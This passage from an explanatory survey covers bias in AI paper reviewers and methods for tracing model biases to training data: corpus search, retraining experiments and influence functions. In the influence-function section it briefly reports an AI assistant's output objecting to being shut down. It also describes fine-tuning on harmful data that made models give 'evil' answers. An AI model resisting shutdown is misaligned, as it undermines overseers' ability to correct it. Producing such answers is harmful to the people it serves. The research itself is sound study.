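Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for cautious wording. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging words per 1,000, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident ones significantly above. Adding hedges to confident text lowered scores in all three models tested. Papers rarely hedge nine times as much as the originals did, and a reviewer could reasonably read "may improve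 accuracy" as a weaker claim than "improves accuracy". The result is therefore better evidence that heavy hedging lowers scores than that ordinary authors would gain much by sounding bolder.

### Papers written by models

Li and colleagues also had DeepSeek models write 100 papers on the same topics as 100 human ICLR papers. The three reviewer models scored the machine-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on average, even though the experimental results in those papers were predicted rather than measured. When people compared 15 of the pairs without knowing who wrote what, they preferred the human paper in 57% of judgements and the machine-written one in 33%. The researchers had picked the 15 pairs where a model most favored the machine-written paper, so people would probably have disagreed with the models less on a random sample.

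*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) changed only the statement of AI use in 150 ICLR submissions and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work than when it said the authors had used no AI. Statements that AI had helped with writing, coding or research made no significant difference.

### Training on model-written reviews

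The audits show which details a finished model reacts to, but not where it learned to do so. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the training data. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review the 2024 papers. They then trained four copies of this reviewer, each on the same number of reviews of the 2024 papers, and varied only the share that the model had written. All four copies reviewed the same 2,000 papers, none of which had appeared in training.

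| Share of model-written reviews in training | 0% | 33% | 66% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that were a 6 | 33.4% | 43.3% | about 40% | 40.0% |
| Difference between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| Spread of reviews across papers | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.580 | 0.579 |

The last two rows show how far apart reviews are in meaning, which software measures by turning each review into a list of numbers. Reviews of the same paper became about 11% more alike between the first column and the last. Low ratings also became rarer. For papers that official reviewers had given a 3, the share of ratings that were a 5 or 6 rose from 54.7% to 68.5%.

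Only the training mixture differed, so either the mixture or chance variation in training caused the narrowing. Chance is unlikely because the values in the second row fall steadily. As in pretraining, the model probably copies the narrower range of ratings in the reviews it learns to predict.

Ho and colleagues then trained another generation of reviewer models. Reviews became even less varied when a model's predecessor had also learned from model-written reviews. These models' reviews of the same paper were 3.0% to 7.9% more alike than those of models whose predecessor had not. When this last round of training used only official reviews, the two groups' reviews were about equally varied, so the effect may be reversible.

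The experiment covers only one small model and a late stage of training. Some official reviews may contain AI-generated text, and the measure of meaning may also reflect style. More varied reviews are not necessarily better.

### Where the other preferences could come from

No one has run a similar experiment for prestige, topic or confident prose. A model could learn from published reviews to prefer certain topics or a certain tone. Models are less likely to have learned their preference for famous universities from reviews, at least those from ICLR, where reviewers officially don't know who wrote the paper.

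Text about careers and citations is a more plausible source for that preference. Howell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano write 8,000 CVs for their invented authors. It gave people at Harvard and Stanford more publications and citations, and more often gave them tenure, though tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive US institutions. It gave tenure to 54.6% of men and 31.1% of women, while the national figures are 53.7% and 40.8%. The CVs show that a model associates prestige with success, but not that this association lowers review scores, and a different model wrote the reviews.

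Post-training is the third possible source of bias. Li and colleagues speculate that it teaches models to favor positive text, which would lower the scores of papers about failures. Raters who like confident answers could similarly teach models to favor confident prose. None of these audits compared a base model with its post-trained version. Soft ratings would make that comparison possible because they need only the probabilities of the scores, not a well-written review.

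### What blinding can fix

Deleting the author's name, university and publication record removes the cues used in the prestige and gender audits. Howell and colleagues point out that this is easier to enforce with a model than with a person, because the model has only the text it is given. But a model can still recognize the work. GPT-4o mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers after the researchers had removed the names, probably because it had learned from preprints or news coverage. It stopped only after the researchers changed titles and abstracts. Alharbi also removed acknowledgements and reference lists, which can reveal who wrote a paper, but a reviewer without the reference list cannot check whether the paper cites the right earlier work.

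Blinding doesn't remove preferences for content or style, whether a model is reviewing papers or choosing which to cite. The 504 papers in the style experiment were already anonymous. Human review has the same limitation, and *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) examines bias against papers that study languages other than English, whoever wrote them. Hiding the statement of AI use would remove the penalty for disclosing that AI wrote a paper, but machine-written prose would keep its advantage. For style, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues recommend testing a reviewer model on rewritten papers before relying on its scores.

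## Finding a source by searching the corpus and retraining on altered data

An audit can show that a model favors famous universities or confident prose, but not which training text, if any, caused the bias. When the training corpus is public, researchers can search it for text that resembles the model's output, which takes little time or compute. They can also change the suspected text, retrain the model and see whether the bias changes. Retraining takes far more time and compute, but only retraining can show that the text caused the bias.

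### Counting phrases in trillions of tokens

Reading through trillions of tokens for every question would take far too long, so search tools sort the corpus in advance. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, do this with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. The toy text "aabaca" has six suffixes, which look like this in alphabetical order:

| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
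|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
| 6 | 5 | ca |

The suffix array is the list of starting positions in the middle column. Because the rows are in order, suffixes that begin with the same phrase are next to each other. To count "a", a program finds the first and last rows that begin with it, rows 1 and 4, so the count is four. It finds each end by repeatedly halving the range of rows it searches. With a trillion rows, this takes about 40 halvings for each end, whether the phrase is common or rare.

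The real index sorts tokens instead of letters and needs 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token itself and 5 for its entry in the sorted list. Indexing a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine and used 10 terabytes of disk space. Counting the occurrences of a phrase of any length then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The indexes for four open corpora cover 5 trillion tokens in total.

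The search is literal. A count of "knockout mice" misses "mice lacking the gene" and includes a sentence that warns against using knockout mice.

### From an answer to matching documents

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this kind of index to link a model's answers to its training text. For the assistant OLMo 2 32B, their tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. It works in five steps:

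1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A passage must consist of whole words and cannot run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages. To find them, it multiplies together the corpus frequencies of each passage's tokens, so long passages with rare words get the lowest values. It keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens in the answer.
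3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight.

An answer of 458 tokens, the average in their test, contains more than 100,000 possible passages, but the tool needs only one lookup per starting position. Each lookup uses all the text from that position to the end of the answer and lands next to the suffix in the corpus that shares the longest opening with it. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

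*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the process with a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One matching passage, "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", is clearly about Dion. Another, "performing at a young age and gained", could come from a biography of almost any musician.

### What a match shows

A match proves that the words are in the training data, but the model may have learned them from another document or produced them by combining familiar phrases. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of an answer or as evidence that it is true. When GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the top document for each answer averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

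A match can still suggest which stage of training an output came from. In one example, a line of arithmetic from the model's answer to a competition problem appeared word for word in its post-training data.

Finding no match is also weak evidence, because a small change of wording hides the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke up the matching passage. The tool did well on 7-token snippets, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high each ranked the true source.

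To explain an implicit bias, researchers need to compare how often the corpus mentions each option with how often the model chooses it. Tracing single answers explains a bias poorly, because a document that matches one proposal for a mouse study does not show why 80 of 100 proposals use mice.

### Comparing counts with behavior

To compare a corpus with a model's behavior, researchers typically count the relevant text for each of many cases, test the model on each case, and check whether the behavior is more common in cases with higher counts. Yahia and colleagues did this for stereotypes, and Kandpal and colleagues for trivia questions.

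*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) repeated the trivia comparison at different points in training. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all learned from the same data in the same order. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, a correlation between counts and accuracy appeared only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models. A study of a small or partly trained model can therefore miss a correlation that appears in a larger, fully trained one.

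A correlation can also mislead, because a third factor may affect both the count and the behavior. In this example with invented numbers, a model answers 200 questions about which country a city is in. The columns separate cities that are mentioned together with their country in few documents from cities for which many documents mention both.

| | Few shared documents | Many shared documents |
|---|---|---|
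| Obscure cities | 24 of 80 correct (30%) | 6 of 20 correct (30%) |
| Famous cities | 16 of 20 correct (80%) | 64 of 80 correct (80%) |
| All cities | 40 of 100 correct (40%) | 70 of 100 correct (70%) |

Overall, accuracy rises from 40% to 70% with the number of shared documents, but among equally famous cities, shared documents make no difference. Famous cities appear in more documents of every kind, including those that name the country, and the model may have learned about them from any of these. Researchers can control for fame by comparing cities within a row, but they can only control for factors they have thought of and can measure.

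### The retraining experiment

A retraining experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide which model sees which text. They first isolate the suspected text. They then train two models with the same design, starting weights and settings, one on the full corpus and one on a corpus with that text removed or altered. Finally they give both models the same test, and repeat the whole procedure with different seeds. If B is the bias score and there are K pairs of models, the estimated effect is

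$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(B_k^{\text{with}} - B_k^{\text{without}}\right)$$

The repeats matter because training is noisy. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, got different results when they retrained a model from the same checkpoint on the same data in the same order. They attribute this to the way training is spread across many chips. In one experiment, accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points over three runs, which gives their average a standard error of about 3.3 points. A difference of two or three points between conditions could therefore easily be chance.

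Good experiments also include controls. One is to check that scores on questions unrelated to the altered text stay about the same. Another is to remove an equal amount of random text, which shows whether a model gets worse just because it has less to learn from. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removing random text barely changed accuracy as long as the evidence for the facts remained.

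Training models on entirely different corpora, as in the comparison of 25 data recipes, can show that the corpus matters but not which part of it matters, because the corpora differ in too many ways.

### Swapping pronouns late in pretraining

In an early experiment from 2023, Biderman and colleagues retrained four Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They took a checkpoint of each from shortly before the end of pretraining and repeated the last 21 billion tokens (7% of training), changing only the masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens (21%) in this way.

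They tested the models on WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two occupations. After a sentence about a mover and a librarian, for example, the model had to choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always chose the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 is chance.

The swap lowered the score at every model size. The largest model went from favoring the stereotyped pronoun to favoring the opposite one. Gender bias scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell for all four models, most clearly for the larger ones, while performance on ordinary text got only slightly worse. The original and retrained models differed only in the pronouns in the final part of their training data, which is good evidence that pronouns in the corpus affect these scores.

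Some of the drop on WinoBias may reflect a general shift toward feminine pronouns rather than a loss of stereotypes. A model that always answered "her" would score 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of male- and female-stereotyped jobs, though such a shift would not push the score below 0.5.

Nadkarni and colleagues later ran a more targeted version on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned a job for which the model showed a bias. In one run they made the pronouns feminine for male-stereotyped jobs, and in another they made them masculine for female-stereotyped jobs. The changes affected 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents in a short stretch of early pretraining, but less than 1% of the tokens.

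In their test, the model chose which of two jobs a pronoun referred to, so a general preference for "she" would not directly change the score. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that went against it. The difference shrank for both models and both groups of jobs. Each result is an average of three runs, but the tests of the larger model used only 29 and 18 sentence pairs.

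### Removing facts as a model learns them

Nadkarni and colleagues used the same approach to test whether co-occurrence explains how models learn facts. They compared checkpoints to find facts that a model had just learned, such as the capital of a country. They then retrained the model from the previous checkpoint on altered data for 150 or 500 steps, five times for each condition.

In one condition, they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as France and Paris, with an unrelated document. This affected 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer for that type of question. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

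In a harsher condition, they replaced every document that mentioned either half (17% to 44% of the documents), and the models failed to learn the facts at all. Documents that mention only Paris or only France seem to contribute too, so counting only documents that mention both leaves out part of the cause. But the models had also trained on thousands of earlier batches that the experiment left unchanged, and documents in those batches that mentioned both may explain some of the accuracy that remained in the milder condition.

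Many science questions do not have two names to search for. For these, the researchers used two search methods to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question. One method matches keywords, and the other matches meaning using a trained model. The table shows the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model on questions it had just learned to answer:

| Test | Original data | Keyword matches replaced | Meaning matches replaced | Always the most common answer |
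|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |

Keyword search, the older and simpler method, found more of the relevant text. Neither method found all of it, and both returned a lot of irrelevant text. When GPT-5 checked samples of the matched documents, the share with enough information to answer the question ranged from 10% to 61%, depending on the test and search method.

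### Replacing every name

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, altered the whole corpus instead of a short stretch. They replaced the names of people, places and other entities with labels such as "PERSON184". A name keeps its label within a document, so the model can follow the text. The numbering restarts in each document, so the model can't connect information about the same person across documents. They then trained matched pairs of models with up to 3 billion parameters, one model in each pair on the original text and the other on the anonymized text.

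Without a passage to consult, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 34.7% on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, after normal training and 3.9% after anonymized training. With a relevant passage, the anonymized model scored higher, at 48.5% against 43.2%. Learning fewer facts about names seems to make a model rely more on the text it is given.

The collapse in recall is less informative than it looks. The standard procedure also replaces names in the questions, and no model can remember where "PERSON1" was born. If the test without passages followed this procedure, the anonymized model would have failed whatever it had learned. (Cohen and colleagues report that their overall trends held when they varied how they anonymized the questions.)

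The method also leaves some social information in the text. The software missed 10% to 13% of the names, and the researchers kept pronouns because they are a basic part of language. A model could therefore still learn to associate certain jobs with "she".

### Reading what a small model learned

Another approach is to train a small model on a corpus whose themes are well known and examine its internal numbers. For *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained one on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot. The novels contain 7.6 million tokens, slightly more than a millionth of the Olmo 3 corpus.

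They examined the model with sparse autoencoders. A language model usually spreads a concept over many internal numbers, and each number helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that learns to rewrite these numbers as a longer list of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit is more likely than one of the original numbers to stand for something a person can recognize. In this study, the autoencoders turned 896 numbers per layer into 2,688 to 4,480 units, with 50 active at once.

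To find out what the units respond to, the researchers wrote 665 short prompts and labeled them with eleven concepts, such as marriage, wealth and duty. For each unit and concept they calculated

$$\Delta P = P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept present}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept absent})$$

and kept units with a positive value. A unit that responded to two concepts counted as a link between them. Gender, family and marriage were closely linked at all depths of the model. In the deepest layer, marriage was also strongly linked to wealth and society, but only weakly to love. Mahran and Simbeck point out that this fits the novels, which often treat marriage as an economic matter.

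Such a reading can show an association inside a model that doesn't appear in its answers, and the layer where it forms. But the results depend heavily on the prompts. One prompt, "His wife", was labeled as male, female and marriage, so a unit that responds to the word "wife" would link women with marriage whatever the corpus contained. Mahran and Simbeck also had no comparison model. The evidence that these links came from the novels would be much stronger if the same network trained on different books did not show them.

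### What retraining can miss

Most of these experiments are small because retraining takes so much computation. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of processor time on specialized chips, including failed runs, to study models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth the size of Olmo 3's corpus. Even at that scale, they had only enough computing time for one random seed. Retraining only a short stretch takes less computation, but the result may not apply to a fully trained model, which has many more chances to learn the same thing.

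Filters also miss indirect evidence. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported a set of facts, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. But removing sentences that used words like "anymore" in their usual negative contexts lowered accuracy on that grammatical pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A short list of words is easier to filter out than every hint about a fact.

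Research on phrases like "a beautiful five days" found that models trained without any such phrases still learned to accept them, because their training data contained related constructions. A preference for mice could survive filtering in the same way. If researchers removed every sentence about knockout mice, the corpus would still contain catalogues of mouse strains and decades of mouse studies on other subjects. A bias that remains after filtering may therefore still come from the corpus.

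Removing text can also change more than the researchers intended. Sindlinger and colleagues found that a model trained without the sentences about Warsaw could do better on the capital of the Czech Republic, because "Warsaw" no longer competed with "Prague". Larger removals have larger side effects. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either half of a fact, which changed 28% to 53% of the tokens. Swapping pronouns changes far less, but it creates false text, such as biographies that call a man "she".

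### Models with undisclosed data

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models or retrain them, so they have to give the same test to models from several companies, or to old and new versions of one model, and compare the results. But these models may differ in size, design and post-training as well as in their data. If GPT-4o has a bias that GPT-3.5 lacks, any of these differences could be the reason. Shared biases are just as hard to trace. Models from different companies favor many of the same papers, perhaps because they learned from similar web text, but similar post-training could have the same effect.

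Kandpal and colleagues found that topics that are rare in one large corpus tend to be rare in others, so an open corpus can serve as a rough substitute for a private one. An open corpus does not help with text that only one company has, such as licensed journals or its users' conversations.

Comparing two versions of a model is more informative when the literature changed between their training cut-offs. Suppose many papers adopt a new dosing formula after the older version's cut-off and before the newer one's. Researchers could measure how much the model's answers changed on that topic and subtract the change on similar topics where the literature stayed the same. This would remove the effect of improvements that apply equally to all topics, but not the effect of a change in post-training that specifically affects advice about doses.

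Lee suggests comparing medical subfields by how much more often published trials succeed than registered trials do, and by how far a model overestimates success. Lee argues that a positive correlation between the two would be evidence that publication bias causes the model's errors. Anyone could run this test on a commercial model, but as with other correlations, this one could have another cause. In a subfield where most treatments fail, journals may leave out more failures, and a model that gives similar forecasts for every subfield would also overestimate success most there, even if publication bias had no effect on it.

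## Estimating the influence of each training example

A retraining experiment tests one suspected group of documents at a time. Testing each of Olmo 3's 3.2 billion web documents separately would mean training the model 3.2 billion times. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate how removing each document would change it. Frank Hampel described them in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The estimates are rough, so their main use is to suggest which documents to remove in a retraining experiment.

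### The formula

An influence function estimates how much a model's loss on one output, called the query, would change if the model had been trained without one example. The query might be the sentence "We generated knockout mice."

Training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss over n examples. Each example z has a gradient, written ∇L(z, θ), which lists how fast the loss on z rises as each weight increases. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. If z then gets a little extra weight ε in the average, the gradients no longer cancel, and the model's weights have to shift until they do. For a small ε, the rate of this shift is

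$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves for every pair of weights, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Where the loss curves sharply, a small change in the weights raises the loss on the other examples more, so the same gradient moves the weights less.

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the query q gives the estimated change in the loss on the query:

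$$I(z,q) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

A positive score means that without z, the loss on the query would rise and the model would give the output a lower probability, so z supported the output. A negative score means that z made the output less likely. Some papers instead describe the effect of adding an example, which reverses the sign.

### An example with three numbers

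Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and is trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9. Its loss on a number z is ½(z − θ)², so training sets θ to the mean, 5. The gradient of the loss on z is θ − z, and the Hessian is 1.

For the number 9, the gradient is 5 − 9 = −4, so the formula estimates that removing 9 shifts θ by −4/3, to 3.67. The actual value is 3, the mean of the remaining numbers. For a query of 6, the gradient is −1, so the estimated rise in its loss is (−1)(−4)/3 = 1.33. The loss actually rises by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5.

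| Number removed | True new θ | Estimated new θ | True change in query loss | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 6 | −0.375 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.33 | −0.375 | −0.33 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.67 | +4.00 | +1.33 |

All three estimates have the right sign, and 9 correctly gets the highest score, but their sizes are inaccurate. The estimate for 2 is impossible, since a loss of 0.5 can't fall by 1.

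The estimate is off partly because the formula divides by 3, although only two numbers remain after the removal, and partly because it treats the query's loss as a straight line when the loss is a curve. Both errors shrink as the data grow. The true shift is (θ − z)/(n − 1) and the estimate is (θ − z)/n, which are nearly equal when n is large. The straight line also leaves out half the square of the shift, which shrinks much faster than the shift itself. If the training data had a thousand copies of each number, removing one 9 would raise the loss on the query by 0.0013347. The formula gives 0.0013333, an error of 0.1%.

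### Why neural networks are harder

The influence function formula assumes that training reached a single lowest point of the loss. Developers stop training before that point, and many different sets of weights can fit the data equally well, so the Hessian may have no inverse. The usual remedy is to use a simplified Hessian and add a small positive number to each entry on its diagonal.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that this remedy also changes what the formula estimates. The score describes how the finished model would respond if one example's contribution to the loss changed slightly, with a penalty for moving far from its current weights and outputs, not how the model would turn out if it were retrained from scratch. An example that sent training in a different direction early on could therefore get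 a low score.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, and each document's gradient has 8 billion entries. Even with shortcuts, the computation is slow. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) reported a test in which one gradient-based method took 80 minutes to score 10,000 chat examples for a model with a billion parameters. At that speed, scoring 3.2 billion documents would take about 49 years on the same hardware. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, but scored only 512 training sequences per run.

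### Three approximations

To save space, researchers often compress each gradient with a random projection, which reduces billions of numbers to tens of thousands while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. They also tend to scale every gradient to the same length, because long documents would otherwise dominate the results. After this scaling, the scores can still be used to rank examples, but they no longer estimate how much the loss would change.

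Gradient similarity, the approximation that needs the least compute, leaves out the Hessian. An example scores highly if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as the query's, meaning that training on either one would move the weights in a similar way. Leaving out the Hessian would lose nothing in the example with three numbers, where the Hessian was 1, but in a language model it ignores that some weights are much easier to move than others.

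TrackStar estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients and gives less weight to directions that many gradients share. Without this down-weighting, if every query had the form "X is located in the following country", the shared wording would lead TrackStar to retrieve text with the same wording about any place.

K-FAC approximates the Hessian more directly. It ignores interactions between layers and describes each layer with two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have about 18 trillion entries, while the two small ones have about 18 million. K-FAC assumes that inputs and gradients are statistically independent, which introduces error. A variant called EK-FAC corrects some of this error with another pass over the data.

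Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced TrackStar and tested it by searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for ones that state a given fact. Ranking by raw gradients put such a sentence in the top ten for 11% of facts. Scaling the gradients to equal length raised this to 36%, and the full TrackStar method reached 50%.

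### What the influential text looks like

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was spread over many sequences, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorizing a handful of passages. In larger models, the influential sequences had more abstract similarities to the output. For example, one output they studied was an answer in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences shared only short strings of words with the answer, and one of them was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

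A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5 recalls facts less well when a question reverses the order of the source text. Co-occurrence counts ignore order, so they will include text that has little influence. The influence study searched only a fraction of the pretraining data and left out part of each model's weights, so it may have missed more influential text.

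Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the 365 million passages of C4 and searched the whole corpus for the sources of 5,415 facts. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes. They measured a passage's influence by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
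|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Search by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar chose changed the model more when it was trained on them for a small extra step. This second test somewhat favors TrackStar, because a gradient describes the effect of such a step. The result is not evidence that removing the passages from the original training would have had a similar effect.

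Many of the influential passages supported an answer without stating it. When the model correctly completed a sentence to say that Alemayehu Shumye died in "Addis Ababa", the most influential passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. When it wrongly said that the word "Présent" is English, one of the most influential passages repeated a website notice that an entry was "only available in English". Such passages make an answer more probable in general. Scientific defaults could arise in the same way if thousands of papers that merely mention mice make "mice" a more likely answer to questions those papers don't address.

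*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) estimated the influence of documents totalling 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Answers to different factual questions depended on mostly separate sets of documents. But in simple mathematical reasoning, a document often had a similar influence on many questions of the same type, and the most influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation, in formulas or code. A habit of analysis, such as fitting a straight-line trend by default, might therefore come from worked examples on unrelated subjects.

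### A test with a known answer

These studies assumed that the influence scores were roughly right. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues checked the scores against retraining. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a certain property. They then kept the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Apart from chance variation in training, the removed sentences must have caused the difference on these queries, so a good influence method should rank those sentences highly.

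The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and the larger of the two model designs had 356 million parameters. The properties were four patterns of English grammar and a set of facts about the world. Each grammar query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked five million sampled sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table shows what share of the top ten sentences had the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

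| Grammar pattern | Queries | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "all cars") | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" (not "I'm playing anymore") | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?" (not "Which ran girls?") | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself") | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

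K-FAC did best on all four patterns. TrackStar was slightly better on facts, but no method got more than 35% of its top ten right on the general corpus or 26% on Wikipedia. Even these rates are far above chance, because the sentences that mention both halves of a fact are usually a tiny part of the five million. The correction in EK-FAC made little difference. The amount of training text also made little difference, except for "himself" and "herself", where models trained on less text gave better results.

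Keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly. It did as well as the best influence method on the word order of questions and worse on the rest. A researcher who already suspects a particular word may therefore not need influence functions. They are more useful for finding sources that nobody thought to search for.

Most of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant to the grammar. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten named only one half of the fact, and 19% named both. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute their high ranking to gradient scaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

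A low hit rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate. Nadkarni and colleagues' retraining experiments suggest that documents mentioning only one half of a fact also help a model learn it, so some of the apparent misses may be real influences. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a study in which Dai and colleagues removed influential sentences that a grammar filter had missed. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random sentences, so at least some of this indirect evidence mattered.

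The choice of method affects which documents a researcher would blame. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Rankings agreed moderately well between methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients, but poorly between methods that use different kinds, such as gradients and shared words. A finding based on one method's top-ranked documents is therefore tentative unless retraining confirms it.

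### Tracing a concept instead of an output

A bias appears across many answers with different wording, but a standard influence function starts from particular outputs. If the query is one proposal for a mouse study of asthma, the top-ranked training documents may be about asthma or may only share the proposal's phrases. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses a direction inside the model as the query instead of an output.

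A direction is a list of numbers, v, that represents a concept in one layer's activations. Researchers can get one by training a simple classifier to recognize the concept from the activations, or from a unit of a sparse autoencoder. The strength of the concept on an input x is f_v(x) = v · a(x), where a(x) is the layer's activation. The score then uses the gradient of this strength in place of the gradient of the query's loss:

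$$I_v(z) = -\nabla f_v(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

With the minus sign, a positive score means that training on z strengthens the concept.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuning data, not on a pretraining corpus. They used four datasets, each half made up of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on these datasets made models give "evil" answers to unrelated questions. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and measured again how "evil" its answers were. For Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets, though the researchers describe its overall performance as comparable to standard influence functions.

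The versions of the method that need less compute may matter more for large corpora. The simplest, Vector Filter, skips gradients and measures how strongly the concept is active when the model processes a training example. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. However, it also gives high scores to text that resembles the model's own output, and training on such text would change the model little.

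For scientific defaults, the hard part is choosing the direction. A direction for "mouse" would lead to text about mice in general, not specifically to text that teaches a model to choose mice when another animal would do just as well. Researchers would need a direction that distinguishes answers that follow the default from equally good answers that do not, and the model may not have one.

### Following an example through training

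The methods above look at a model at the end of training. Trajectory-based methods instead start from the step k at which the model saw an example and follow its effect through all the later steps. For plain gradient descent, with T steps in total, the estimated rise in the query's loss if that step had skipped z is

$$\eta_k\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top} M_{T-1}\cdots M_{k+2}\,M_{k+1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k), \qquad M_t = I-\eta_t H_t$$

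Here η_t is the learning rate, which sets the size of step t, H_t is the Hessian for the examples used in that step, and I is the identity matrix. Each M_t describes how one later step shrinks or otherwise changes the original effect. This approach does not assume that training reached a minimum.

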